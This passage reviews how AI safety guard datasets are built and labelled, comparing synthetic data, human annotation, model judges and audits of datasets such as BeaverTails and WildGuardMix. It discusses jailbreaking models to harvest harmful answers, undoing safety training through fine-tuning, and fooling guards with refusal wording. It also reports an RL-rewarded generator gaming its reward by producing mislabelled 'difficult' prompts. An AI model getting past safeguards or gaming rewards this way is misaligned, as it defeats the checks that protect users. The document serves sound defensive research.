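
Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tried generated data on a wider range of harms in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*. They built a guard from a model with only 300 million parameters. They started from public datasets and prompts written by human red-teamers, then used models to generate a million new prompts, half safe and half unsafe. Ordinary models wrote the safe prompts and uncensored models wrote the unsafe ones, so the guard may partly have learned to distinguish between the two kinds of model.

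The table gives the guard's F1 on four test sets, with and without the generated prompts, alongside the best earlier result the team cites.

| Test set | Original data | With a million generated prompts | Earlier best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.6 | 88.1 | 86.1 |
| WildGuard | 82.9 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ToxicChat | 49.2 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.2 | 64.7 | 81.4 |

The generated prompts improved the guard's results slightly on every test set. On WildGuard, the guard had already beaten the earlier result without them. On ToxicChat, it did better with 100,000 generated prompts than with a million.

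Filtering the generated prompts improved results on ToxicChat more than adding more of them did. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the prompts that resembled real ToxicChat examples, the F1 on that test set rose from 55 to 77, well above the earlier best. After they tried several ways of cleaning and extending the data, the guard beat earlier results on three of the four test sets. Much of the improvement came from selection, though, and choosing text that resembles one test set may not help on others. The team suspects that the guard did poorly on the OpenAI set because its training data covered too few of the harms in that set.

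They also found that when they rewarded a generator for writing prompts that were difficult for the guard, it began to write unsafe prompts where it should have written safe ones, and vice versa. These prompts were difficult only because their labels were wrong. The problem is easy to miss, and the team noticed it by reading the output.

This guard checks only prompts, as in the work by Cunningham and colleagues. The study is therefore more direct evidence for generating prompts than for generating answers, though the lesson about filtering probably applies to both.

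### What new text can do that old text cannot

The strongest argument for generating harmful answers is that a team with a working pipeline can replace the generator whenever a better one appears, so the text can keep coming from the kind of model a guard will have to monitor. Nobody can update BeaverTails in this way. Researchers only get this advantage if they use a capable generator and check that its answers are better. The Apple team used uncensored versions of Mistral models from 2023, and a small uncensored model may know little more about a technical subject than Alpaca-7B did.

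Generation also lets researchers control the balance of topics. A dataset built from existing questions inherits the balance of its sources, which is why the one Huang and colleagues assembled has 144 questions about illegal activity and only 34 about adult content. With a written policy, a team can request as many examples in each category as it wants. It can also request harmless questions that closely resemble the harmful ones, which are probably the examples that most help a guard avoid false alarms.

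Generating answers has a clear advantage when policies change. Sharma and colleagues moved from weapons in general to chemical weapons by writing a new constitution, and when they noticed weaknesses in their classifiers during development, they could adapt the classifiers without collecting data by hand. The BeaverTails team, by contrast, needed two weeks just to agree on the rules with its annotators. Relabelling old answers under a new policy can be a cheap alternative, as Campbell and colleagues showed, but it can't help if the new policy covers a kind of harm that the old answers don't contain.

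Finally, fewer people have to read the material. The two annotators who worked with Mishra and colleagues read only 1,050 exchanges and left the rest to the judge, whereas people made all 333,963 annotations in BeaverTails. Generation doesn't remove the burden completely, since Bakman and colleagues wrote unsafe examples themselves and Huang and colleagues filtered everything by hand. The drawback is that a judge's mistakes go unnoticed in text that nobody reads.

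### Do providers allow it?

Generating harmful answers may break the terms under which a developer offers its model. Meta's use policy for Llama 2, for example, prohibits generating content that promotes violence, terrorism, harassment or other crimes, and also covers malicious code and self-harm. As Bakman and colleagues reprint it, the policy makes no exception for safety research. They reprint it because they gave it to their judge as the definition of a harmful reply, so it would forbid a Llama 2 user from producing the content the judge is meant to detect.

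Usage policies differ between models and change over time, and some open-weight models have permissive licences that do not list prohibited uses. Terms for commercial services often restrict attempts to bypass safeguards, and many also restrict using a model's output to train other models. The second restriction could affect a guard model trained on jailbroken answers even if the provider did not object to the jailbreak. A research team should read the terms for the exact model and version it plans to use, and ask for written permission if the terms are unclear.

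Developers can give people permission to attack their models. Anthropic, for example, invited people to attack its prototype and paid them $95,000 in total. But an invitation to look for weaknesses doesn't necessarily include the right to publish the answers or train on them. Developers that generate text with their own models avoid this problem, which gives them an advantage over outside researchers.

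### Do uncensored models make jailbreaking unnecessary?

If a downloaded model will comply with most harmful requests, researchers usually don't need to jailbreak an aligned one to collect harmful text in bulk. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that makers of guard training data often already take harmless answers from aligned models and harmful ones from unaligned models.

Aligned models tend to refuse harmful requests, so in the training sets WildGuardMix and GR-Train, refusal phrases in answers to such requests appear almost exclusively under the label "harmless". Guard models can learn to rely on these phrases instead of the content. In tests on nine guard models from six families, adding refusal wording to a harmful answer could change the verdict to harmless. Aegis 2.0 reduces the problem without a jailbreak by including more varied safe answers, such as replies that redirect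 the user without an outright refusal.

The case for jailbreaking is stronger when it matters which model wrote the text. A developer who wants to know what its own chatbot writes when its safeguards fail can't find out from somebody else's uncensored model, which may have different knowledge and a different style. Outsiders can't download the weights of a closed model, so a researcher who wants harmful text from one has to jailbreak it, unless the provider offers a fine-tuning service that can undo the safety training. Either method may break the provider's terms.

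## The case for generated text checked by people

A model can write and label thousands of answers overnight, and most of its labels will probably be right. People are slower and cost more, but they catch mistakes the model doesn't. One possible compromise is to have models write and label answers in bulk and have people check the ones that models label badly.

The hard part is finding the bad labels without having people read everything. PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 all combine model-written answers with human and automated labelling, but people did very different jobs in each.

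### Who writes the text

For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had models write the answers and 77.6% of the prompts. They fine-tuned three newer Llama models on Alpaca's instruction data. They then gave human-written examples for each of the 19 harm categories to the largest of these models and to WizardLM-30B, an uncensored model, and asked for new prompts at three levels of severity. The two smaller models and the original Alpaca-7B answered them. To avoid near-identical answers, the team generated one answer per prompt and then ten more, kept the three least similar to the first, and discarded garbled text. They found 32% less garbled or unclear text than in BeaverTails.

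For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmful requests on narrow topics such as body shaming, which made the requests more specific and varied. When an early version of their guard model kept misclassifying answers that comply but add a warning, they had GPT-4 write more answers of that kind.

Ghosh and colleagues took the prompts for Aegis 2.0 from existing collections and generated only the answers. About 30% of the answers were refusals they added from Gemma, which they labelled "safe" without human annotation because Gemma was instructed to refuse.

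### Where people come in

The 28 annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF saw GPT-4's verdict on each answer, with a paragraph of reasoning, before giving their own. They could accept or overrule it. Ji and colleagues added this step because manual labels had stayed inconsistent even after extensive training. They didn't let a model do all the labelling because most models tend to refuse to handle sensitive material.

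An annotator who marks a pair unsafe also chooses its harm categories and a severity level. Minor harm is something a person can deal with alone, moderate harm needs the authorities or a professional, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. 72.5% of the unsafe pairs are moderate, so the scale doesn't separate most cases from one another.

GPT-4 labelled the pairs of prompts and answers in WildGuardMix's training data, and people checked a sample of 500 items. Their majority vote matched 92% of GPT-4's labels for whether the prompt was harmful and 95% for whether the answer was a refusal, but only 82% for whether the answer was harmful. If the 82% rate holds for all 35,642 pairs labelled this way, people would reverse about 6,400 of the labels for whether the answer was harmful.

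The test set was checked more carefully. Three people judged each of 1,725 pairs without seeing any model's verdict. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers at least 80% of the time in a screening task.

In Aegis 2.0, at least three of 12 annotators independently labelled each conversation as a whole. This kept the task manageable, but it meant that a majority vote of three models determined which answers in the unsafe conversations were themselves harmful.

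That jury was essential. When the team instead copied the conversation's human label onto the answer, their guard's F1 for judging answers fell from 75.3 to 51.1 on WildGuard's test set and from 78.9 to 52.1 on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Even careful human labels were too coarse for this use because they applied to the whole conversation.

The jury has its own weaknesses. Ghosh and colleagues chose its members and instructions by how closely the resulting labels matched WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's labels, so the answer labels in Aegis 2.0 partly and indirectly reflect GPT-4's judgement. Two of the three jurors are also Mistral models, and they label answers that another Mistral model wrote.

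### Settling disagreements

Ji and colleagues accepted or rejected labels in whole batches. GPT-4 inspected 20% of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80% of those labels passed. A human quality team then sampled 10% and the researchers another 5 to 10%, both with a threshold of 85%. GPT-4 went first because human inspection had become the bottleneck. But GPT-4 had also suggested the labels, so it would tend to pass a batch whose annotators had simply accepted its suggestions, and only the later human checks could catch this.

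Rao and colleagues settled disagreements over the test set by majority vote and removed items on which no two annotators agreed, which was possible because they could answer "unsure". Agreement was lowest on whether an answer was harmful, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then ran GPT-4 over the set and reread every item where its output differed from the majority vote.

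This recheck can correct human errors, but it can only increase agreement with GPT-4, because the labels are binary and changing one that disagrees with GPT-4 makes it agree. Mistakes that GPT-4 shares with the annotators remain. Rao and colleagues then used this test set to compare GPT-4 with a guard trained on GPT-4's labels, and both may have benefited a little from the recheck.

The size of the test set is also unclear. Filtering should have left fewer than 1,725 pairs, yet the paper reports 1,766 labels for harmful answers, 1,777 for refusals and 1,756 for prompts.

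Aegis 2.0 also uses a majority vote, and its annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Team leads re-evaluated a sample and sent corrections back with explanations. Annotators could mark unclear cases "Needs Caution", which became the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples. Ghosh and colleagues counted all of these as safe in their own experiments. A stricter developer could count them as unsafe, relabelling 13% of the examples without anyone rereading them.

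| Dataset | What people labelled | What they saw | What settled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Every pair: safety, harm category and severity | The pair, with GPT-4's verdict and reasoning | Batch inspections by GPT-4, a quality team and researchers |
| WildGuardMix | The test set and a 500-item sample of the training set | In the test set, the pair alone | A vote of three, then a reread where GPT-4 disagreed |
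| Aegis 2.0 | Whole conversations, but not the added refusals | The conversation alone | A vote of at least three people, then a jury of three models for answers in unsafe conversations |

None of these projects quite assigns people the cases that a model labels badly. In Aegis 2.0, models do the labelling that people did not do, and in the WildGuardMix recheck, a model flags human labels for people to reconsider.

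It is also hard to tell how much the people checking the text contributed. Ji and colleagues report that models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beat models trained on BeaverTails on harmlessness in more than 86% of comparisons. However, the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labelling, so joint annotation may explain little of the improvement.

### What a full audit finds

Checking only a sample leaves most labels unreviewed. In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models generated and filtered the items for a safety benchmark, and people then checked every item that remained. The benchmark labels agent trajectories rather than single answers. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps using software tools, and a trajectory is the full record of its requests, actions and results. The trajectories average about nine turns and 3,950 tokens.

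Every trajectory is labelled safe or unsafe. Unsafe ones also have three finer labels, for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. Two reviewers read each trajectory and its existing labels, and a third settled any disagreement. All five reviewers were graduate students on the research team.

| Label | Changed | Items checked | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
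| Source of the risk | 64 | 497 | 12.9% |
| How the agent failed | 67 | 497 | 13.5% |
| Resulting harm | 34 | 497 | 6.8% |

The 165 finer corrections fell on 129 trajectories, so about a quarter of the unsafe ones had at least one wrong label. The audit took at least 2,000 readings and corrected only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, so it would have been much more useful to a team that wants to know what kind of harm a guard misses than to one that needs only the verdict.

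The 0.5% figure shouldn't be expected elsewhere, because the generator planned each trajectory as safe or unsafe before writing it, and a model had already filtered out trajectories that didn't fit their labels. Someone who collects answers from a jailbroken model doesn't know in advance whether an answer will be safe or unsafe. GPT-4's 18% disagreement with people over harmful answers in WildGuardMix is probably a better guide there.

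The finer labels may also contain more errors than the audit found. Three annotators independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories, using only the definitions and rules. They matched the audited labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 67.3% of the time on how the agent failed. They therefore disagreed with about a third of the failure labels, while the audit had changed only 13.5%. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to categories with similar meanings. That is surely part of the reason, but the reviewers may also have kept some labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The annotators didn't check the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

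### What a limited budget buys

Suppose a team has generated 10,000 prompt–answer pairs and wants to use 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The prices and error rates in this example are invented. One human judgement costs $0.50, so having three people vote on a pair costs $1.50. A label from a judge model costs $0.01.

Two judges each get 10% of the pairs wrong, and both are wrong on 4%. There are only two possible labels, so the judges agree whenever both are wrong. They disagree when only one is wrong, which happens on 12% of the pairs (6% for each judge). The human vote is wrong on 2% of the pairs the judges agree on and 10% of those they disagree on, which are harder.

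| Plan | Cost | Wrong training labels | Wrong test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label everything | $15,000 | 266 | 30 |
| People label only what the judges dispute | $2,000 | 468 | 52 |
| People label only the test set, and one judge labels the rest | $1,590 | 900 | 30 |
| People label the test set and the disputed training pairs | $3,300 | 468 | 30 |

Labelling everything by hand leaves the fewest errors, and most of them are in cases that people also find difficult. Labelling only the disputed pairs saves $13,000, but the 400 pairs that both judges got wrong keep their wrong labels because nobody checks them. Forty of those pairs are in the test set, where a guard that has learned the same mistakes as the judges will score well on them.

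Labelling only the test set lets the team measure its guard fairly but leaves one training label in ten wrong. Rao and colleagues did roughly this, though they also checked a sample of the training labels. They paid their annotators $4,305 in total, so a small team can afford a human-labelled test set.

The last plan, which combines the two, looks like the best value. It costs a little over a fifth as much as labelling everything, gives an equally accurate test set, and removes nearly half of the errors that a single judge would leave in the training set.

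The result depends heavily on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If both were wrong on the same 8% of pairs instead of 4%, they would disagree on only 400 pairs. Labelling only those would cost $800, and the judges would appear more reliable, but the number of wrong labels would rise from 520 to 840. Ghosh and colleagues faced a similar problem when choosing their jury, and left out one large model because its labels closely matched those of two others.

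Having people label a small random sample of undisputed pairs guards against this. In the original example, labelling 300 pairs would cost $450 and should find about 14 of the shared errors. That is too few to repair the dataset, but enough to show the team that the judges are making the same mistakes.

### Do people defer to the model's label?

The main objection to this approach is that people who see a model's label may accept it without judging the text themselves. Their approval would then add cost and credibility but not much accuracy.

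The best evidence on how model suggestions affect human labels comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. They tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, while others saw tags from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. When the researchers graded the models against these labels, the models' scores went up.

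The suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of quotations, annotators without suggestions took 54 seconds per item, while those with suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, although they also answered an extra question about the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Annotators with suggestions also felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they were probably no more careless.

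This was a subjective task, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for harmful answers. Clear instructions for a theft leave less room for suggestion than a vague remark about vaccines. But many safety labels are subjective too, as the low agreement on WildGuardMix shows.

Other studies suggest that task design affects how well people check AI labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI-labelled tables of emissions data let more errors through when they had to correct each error they flagged. Participants who liked AI less were more accurate. Checkers may also become less critical over time, since annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) questioned a model's labels at first but grew comfortable with them.

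PKU-SafeRLHF looks vulnerable on both counts. Its annotators worked full time and could see GPT-4's verdicts, and to overrule a "safe" verdict they also had to choose a category and a severity level. Their agreement with GPT-4 was 82.3%, so they didn't accept every verdict. But we can't tell from that figure how often they would have disagreed if they had judged the answers before seeing GPT-4's verdicts.

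Hiding the model's label at first is a simple remedy. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling speakers' attributes, annotators judged each example before seeing the model's label, and an expert reviewed the disagreements. The model still helped by catching examples that people had overlooked. Not every team accepts the inconvenience. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried hiding a model's emotion labels from two annotators, then went back to showing them for the main check.

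A team that can't have annotators judge every pair blind could hide the model's label on a random tenth of the pairs. If annotators agree with the label much more often when they can see it, the difference in agreement rates is an estimate of how much they defer to the model.

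## How accurate the labels are

About three people labelled each prompt–answer pair in the larger version of BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues report that annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62.39% of the time when ranking answers by helpfulness and 60.91% when ranking them by harmlessness.

These percentages don't directly measure how many labels are wrong, because two annotators can agree by chance or make the same mistake.

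### What 81.68% agreement implies

Annotators labelled 55.36% of the pairs unsafe. Two people who handed out labels at random in that proportion would both choose "unsafe" 30.6% of the time (0.5536 × 0.5536) and both choose "safe" 19.9% of the time (0.4464 × 0.4464). They would therefore agree on about 51% of the pairs without reading any of them. Chance-corrected agreement measures how far the annotators got from that level towards perfect agreement:

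(0.8168 − 0.5057) / (1 − 0.5057) = 0.63

The annotators of the WildGuardMix test set reached only 0.50 on harmful answers, so 0.63 is respectable for this kind of task.

The agreement rate also gives a rough estimate of how often a single annotator is wrong. The estimate assumes that annotators make mistakes independently and err equally often on safe and unsafe pairs, at a rate *e*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.8168, which gives an *e* of about 10%. A majority vote of three annotators is wrong only when at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 3%.

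BeaverTails-30k has one label per pair, so at a 10% error rate, about 3,000 of its 30,207 labels would be wrong. In the larger version, a majority vote would reduce the error rate to about 3%, leaving about 2,900 errors among 99,734 pairs, but a researcher who trains on every annotation as a separate row keeps the 10% error rate. Ties are rarely a problem, as Kumar and colleagues found only nine answers with tied votes when they processed about 291,000 rows of the dataset.

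Quality checks also support the 10% estimate. After two months of work, the annotators' labels matched the researchers' judgement in 88% to 92% of checks, up from 60% to 70% at the start.

The calculation has two weak points. The first is that Ji and colleagues give no formula for their agreement rate. It is most naturally read as the chance that two annotators give the same pair the same label, but other readings are possible and lead to very different error rates.

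| What 81.68% might measure | Error rate of one annotator | Error rate of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| How often two annotators give the same label | 10% | 3% |
| How often all three annotators give the same label | 7% | 1% |
| How often an annotator matches the majority of three, counting their own vote | 24% | 15% |

The other weak point is the assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. Some pairs are hard for everybody, and annotators who follow the same instructions will make some of the same mistakes. In an extreme case, annotators would always be right about clear pairs and guess at random on the rest. An agreement rate of 81.68% would then mean that they guessed on 37% of the pairs. A majority vote among random guesses is still wrong half the time, so 18% of the majority labels would be wrong, although "wrong" means little for an ambiguous pair.

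Both accounts predict that three annotators will all agree on about 73% of pairs, so the rate of unanimous votes can't show which is closer to the truth. Keeping only the unanimous pairs is still a sensible precaution. It would cut the share of wrong labels to about 0.1% if errors are independent and about 6% in the coin-toss case. But it would also discard more than a quarter of the data, including most of the difficult cases that a guard model needs to learn.

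Neither account covers mistakes that every annotator shares. Agreement among annotators can't reveal those at all, and finding them takes an outside check.

### Rankings and weakly aligned models

The rankings are much less reliable than the safety labels. If the two agreement figures describe choices between two answers, chance agreement is 50%, and agreement corrected for chance is only 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. A single annotator would then rank the wrong answer first about a quarter of the time.

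The harmlessness figure is odd, though. Annotators had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones, which should have made this the easier ranking, yet they agreed on it slightly less. Perhaps few comparisons involved one safe and one unsafe answer. Or the figure may count how often annotators agreed on the full order of three or more answers. Two people who order three answers at random will match only one time in six, so 61% would then be quite good.

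A more reliable way to build preference pairs for safety training is to ignore the rankings and match an answer labelled "safe" with one labelled "unsafe" for the same prompt. If 3% of majority labels are wrong, about 6% of these pairs would contain a wrong label, and very few would have both labels wrong.

Disagreement also depends on which model wrote the text. The BeaverTails guard, GPT-4 and human annotators disagreed most over the Alpaca models' replies. Ji and colleagues conclude that the three labelled safe pairs similarly and differed somewhat on unsafe ones. This makes sense, because a polite refusal is easy to label and a better-aligned model produces many of them. An error rate measured on a well-behaved chatbot's replies will therefore be too low for a collection of harmful answers, whether they are newly generated or come from Alpaca-7B.

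### The CourtGuard audit

An outside check of BeaverTails found more errors than a majority vote should leave. *CourtGuard* reports a flip rate of 14.67% for a sample of the dataset, which corresponds to 22 of 150 pairs. Because the sample is small, the true rate for pairs chosen the same way could plausibly be between 10% and 21%.

The audit began as an attempt to understand why CourtGuard disagreed with the labels in several datasets. CourtGuard judges an answer by staging a debate. One model argues that the answer breaks a written policy, another defends the answer, and a third scores the arguments and gives a verdict. The policies came from OpenAI and from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI safety benchmarks. When the verdict contradicted a dataset's label, three people reviewed the case and changed the label only if they all agreed with the system's reasoning.

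Parts of this design make the flip rate too low. Nobody reviewed the pairs on which the system and the original label agreed, so any mistake they shared went uncorrected. The original label was also kept if even one auditor disagreed with changing it.

Another part probably makes it too high. The auditors were reviewing the system's reasoning, and people who see a model's suggestion tend to adopt it, as the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed. Still, when the best-scoring version of the system contradicted about 37 of the 150 labels, the auditors kept roughly 15 of them.

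Nearly every label that the audit changed must have gone from "unsafe" to "safe". ShieldGemma 9B, a guard model that called almost everything in the sample safe, matched 18% of the labels before the audit and 33% after it, a gain as large as the share of labels that changed. This direction is surprising because *CourtGuard* describes the audit as focusing on content that its system flagged as a violation. But all five BeaverTails changes that the paper prints as examples also went from "unsafe" to "safe".

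The sample wasn't typical of the dataset either. The scores reported for the guards imply that about 140 of the 150 pairs (93%) were labelled "unsafe", compared with 55% of annotations in BeaverTails as a whole. The auditors therefore overturned about 16% of the "unsafe" labels in the sample. Because the audit provides almost no evidence about "safe" labels, applying the 14.67% figure to the whole dataset would be a mistake.

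### Mistakes or a different policy?

The auditors used different rules from the original annotators, so the flip rate mixes mistakes with differences in policy.

The original "unsafe" labels on two of the printed answers look like plain mistakes. One answer describes foxglove and warns that it can be toxic, and the other lists what forensic investigators look for when they find a body. Nothing in the BeaverTails instructions seems to make either answer unsafe. Perhaps the annotators reacted to an alarming word. A third answer gives the racial make-up of taxi drivers. An annotator who marked it unsafe may have been following the instructions, which warn that even correct statistics about race can be controversial and ask for a cautious reply.

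*CourtGuard* attributes most of the BeaverTails changes to differences in policy and in what the labels cover. The policy explanation is plausible, since BeaverTails has broad categories, such as controversial topics and non-violent unethical behaviour, that are narrower in the other policies. The coverage explanation is less convincing. A harmful question followed by a refusal counts as safe in BeaverTails, and a stricter rule would change such labels from "safe" to "unsafe", but hardly any labels changed in that direction.

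If individual annotators err independently 10% of the time, the earlier arithmetic implies that about 8% of their "unsafe" labels should be wrong, which is roughly half the share that the auditors overturned. The rest could come from policy differences, mistakes the annotators shared, or a sample with unusually many hard cases. It is unclear whether the sample used individual labels or majority votes, which should contain fewer mistakes.

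A cleaner audit would draw pairs at random, hide the existing labels, and ask new reviewers to apply the BeaverTails instructions. Labelling the same pairs again under a second policy would show how much of the disagreement comes from the rules. Without such an audit, the best estimate is that reviewers applying a modern policy would probably reject a noticeable minority of the "unsafe" labels in BeaverTails, and that some of those labels were probably wrong even under the original instructions.

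### When "safer" doesn't mean safe

Some labels are accurate but don't measure what a later user wants to know. The preference labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are the clearest case. Annotators have to mark one of two answers as safer, even if both help with a theft.

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to filter 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, keeping those with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Only 6,962 pairs (16%) qualified. Almost all the others failed because GPT-4o-mini rated the preferred answer unsafe. It rated only 2.1% of the rejected answers safe. It rated about 90% of all the answers unsafe, so most pairs had to consist of two unsafe answers.

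An annotator can rank two harmful answers correctly, so the 84% figure doesn't mean that 84% of the labels were wrong. Such rankings are useful for training a model to measure degrees of harm, but they are poor for teaching refusal, because training would favour the milder harmful answer. PKU-SafeRLHF has a separate human safety label for every answer, and a team could use that label to select answers and avoid most of the problem without a new judge.

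Some rankings look wrong. In one pair that Kumar and colleagues print, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to take petrol without paying. The preferred answer makes a suggestion for hiding the plate, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help.

Kumar and colleagues combined the filtered data with pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF that had passed the same filter (only 8% did), for a total of 10,931 pairs. They used these to train an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B with ordinary direct preference optimization, which reduced its average rate of harmful answers on three safety tests from 92% to 22%.

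Kumar and colleagues also tried 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, each with one answer that annotators had voted safe and one they had voted unsafe for the same prompt. The harmful rate fell only to 72%, despite four times as much data. The trained model gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one in 63% of held-out BeaverTails pairs, compared with 89% of held-out pairs from the filtered set. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier.

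Wrong labels can't easily explain a gap that large. Even if 16% of the "unsafe" labels were wrong, the answer labelled safe would still be the safer one in most pairs. One small model wrote both answers in every BeaverTails pair, which makes the good and bad examples more alike, and this probably matters. The filter removed doubtful pairs from both the training and test data, which makes the filtered test easier. GPT-4o-mini both chose the filtered pairs and graded the final models, so a model trained on its judgements had an advantage. The BeaverTails results come from a single training run for each model and method.

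### A judge keeps only the harm it recognises

People can label newly generated answers about as consistently as older ones. For a separate test in *CourtGuard*, three annotators applied the MLCommons policy to 850 answers in nine groups, most of them replies to jailbreak prompts. Their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.786. That figure is slightly inflated because *CourtGuard* counts two groups as perfect agreement, although they received only one kind of label, which makes chance-corrected agreement undefined. The remaining seven groups average 0.72 and range from 0.48 to 0.89.

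Most generated datasets are too large for people to label by hand, so their makers use an automated judge and keep only the answers it labels harmful. A dataset built this way can look very accurate when somebody checks it, because the judge's worst mistakes, the harmful answers it labelled harmless, have been removed.

In this invented example, a model writes 1,000 harmful answers. The harm is plain in 800 of them and subtle in the other 200, perhaps because those answers open with a warning or use dry technical language. The judge recognises 95% of the plain answers and 40% of the subtle ones.

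| Kind of harm | Written | Kept by the judge | Share of all written | Share of all kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 800 | 760 | 80% | 90% |
| Subtle | 200 | 80 | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 840 | 100% | 100% |

The share of subtle answers is about half as large in the 840 as in the full 1,000. A reviewer who reads only the 840 may still conclude that the labels are perfect, because every one of those answers is harmful. A guard that copied the judge exactly would catch every answer in a test set drawn from the 840, but only 84% of all 1,000, and it would miss 120 of the 200 subtle ones. The damage is worse if the team uses the 160 rejected answers as examples of safe text, because this trains the guard to classify subtle harm as safe.

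Real judges' errors can be just as lopsided. To check GPT-4o-mini, Kumar and colleagues drew 100 answers that it had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing the model's labels, then settled their disagreements. The model matched them on 93% of the answers, but 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful answers that it had labelled safe.

A collection of answers that this judge labels unsafe would therefore be about 99% accurate by the researchers' standard, but it could still leave out many harmful answers. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 answers and the judge labels 2,000 of them unsafe. If the same error rates held, 1,980 of those would be harmful, but so would 1,040 of the 8,000 labelled safe. The collection would be missing about a third of the harmful answers.

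A stronger judge model isn't necessarily more accurate. On the same 200 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the researchers' labels 91% of the time, Llama Guard 2 84.5%, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 only 82%. A capable model may apply a different standard of harm from the researchers', which would lower its agreement with them. The remedy is for people to check a random sample of both the answers the judge rejects and the ones it keeps.

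Selecting on human labels can also remove the less obvious kinds of harm, as when a researcher keeps only the BeaverTails pairs with unanimous labels. But BeaverTails still contains the disputed answers, so other researchers can go back to them. They can't do that when a team publishes only the filtered output of a generator.

### Correcting old labels with new models

Guard developers also use judges to clean up the labels in public datasets. These projects cover far more text than the CourtGuard audit, but people check much less of it.

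In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) describe a commercial guard from their company, FutureAGI. They collected texts about toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a model's instructions, mostly from public sources, and found that many of the original labels seemed to depend on keywords. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain and relabel each item, and checked samples of its proposals by hand over several rounds. Gemini changed 20.9% of 48,218 text labels, 9,738 from violating to acceptable and 341 from acceptable to violating. If the category counts they report are final, it removed about a third of the original violation labels.

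Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, started with 1.9 million labelled prompts and answers from existing safety datasets. They used a judge model, GLM-5.1, to label each one again. They kept the original label if the new one matched it, and otherwise ran the judge three more times. If those runs all gave the same new label, human experts confirmed the change or removed the item. If the runs disagreed, the item was labelled "borderline". The process kept 58.46% of the data.

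The other 41.54% probably includes duplicates, formatting failures or other losses that the paper doesn't itemize, so it shouldn't be read as the share of items with bad labels. The described procedure removes only items on which the experts overruled the judge. If that explained the whole figure, the experts would have overruled the judge on almost 800,000 items, far more than a team could plausibly have read.

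Repeated votes by one model also have limited value. Disagreement between the votes shows which cases are doubtful, and the "borderline" label avoids forcing those cases into "safe" or "unsafe". But if the model misclassifies a type of harm, it can make the same error in all four votes.

The finished guard has only 4 billion parameters, but it reached an average F1 of 88.6 on ten sets of prompts and 87.0 on seven sets of answers, and it beat larger guards overall. Liu and colleagues changed the training method as well as the labels, however, so the scores don't show how much the relabelling contributed.

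*Protect* and the BeaverTails part of the CourtGuard audit both changed labels from harmful to harmless. Older datasets may have flagged too much, which the foxglove example supports, or current models may be too lenient. GPT-4o-mini's 13 missed harms show that at least one popular judge is lenient, and an audit that relies on such a judge will find many false alarms and few misses in the original labels.

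The evidence slightly favours the first explanation. The CourtGuard auditors also changed labels in another dataset, HarmBench, from safe to unsafe, including the label on an answer that gave details of making an illegal drug, so their system wasn't always lenient. Avinash and colleagues don't report how often people independently agreed with Gemini's changes, which would have been the best test of their result.

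### Does "harmful" mean usable?

Most harm labels don't record whether dangerous instructions would work. An answer that explains how to make a weapon breaks a safety policy either way, so its label can be correct and still omit this important information.

BeaverTails doesn't record whether an answer is correct. Its safety labels don't cover most factual errors, and its annotators were told to rank detailed and specific answers higher for helpfulness but to leave correctness out. A confident, detailed and completely wrong set of instructions could therefore rank first for helpfulness.

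Accuracy is a particular concern for jailbroken answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss of accuracy as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy:

loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of a set of questions correctly and a jailbroken copy answers 60% correctly, the loss is 25% of the original accuracy. The calculation leaves out questions that the jailbroken model still refuses, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from the jailbreak's success rate.

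Checking the accuracy of weapons instructions takes expert knowledge and is itself risky. Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and making models treat them as forbidden. They found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by anywhere from very little to 92%, even among jailbreaks that overcame refusals about equally often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports losses of 34% and 56% for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, under two jailbreaks.

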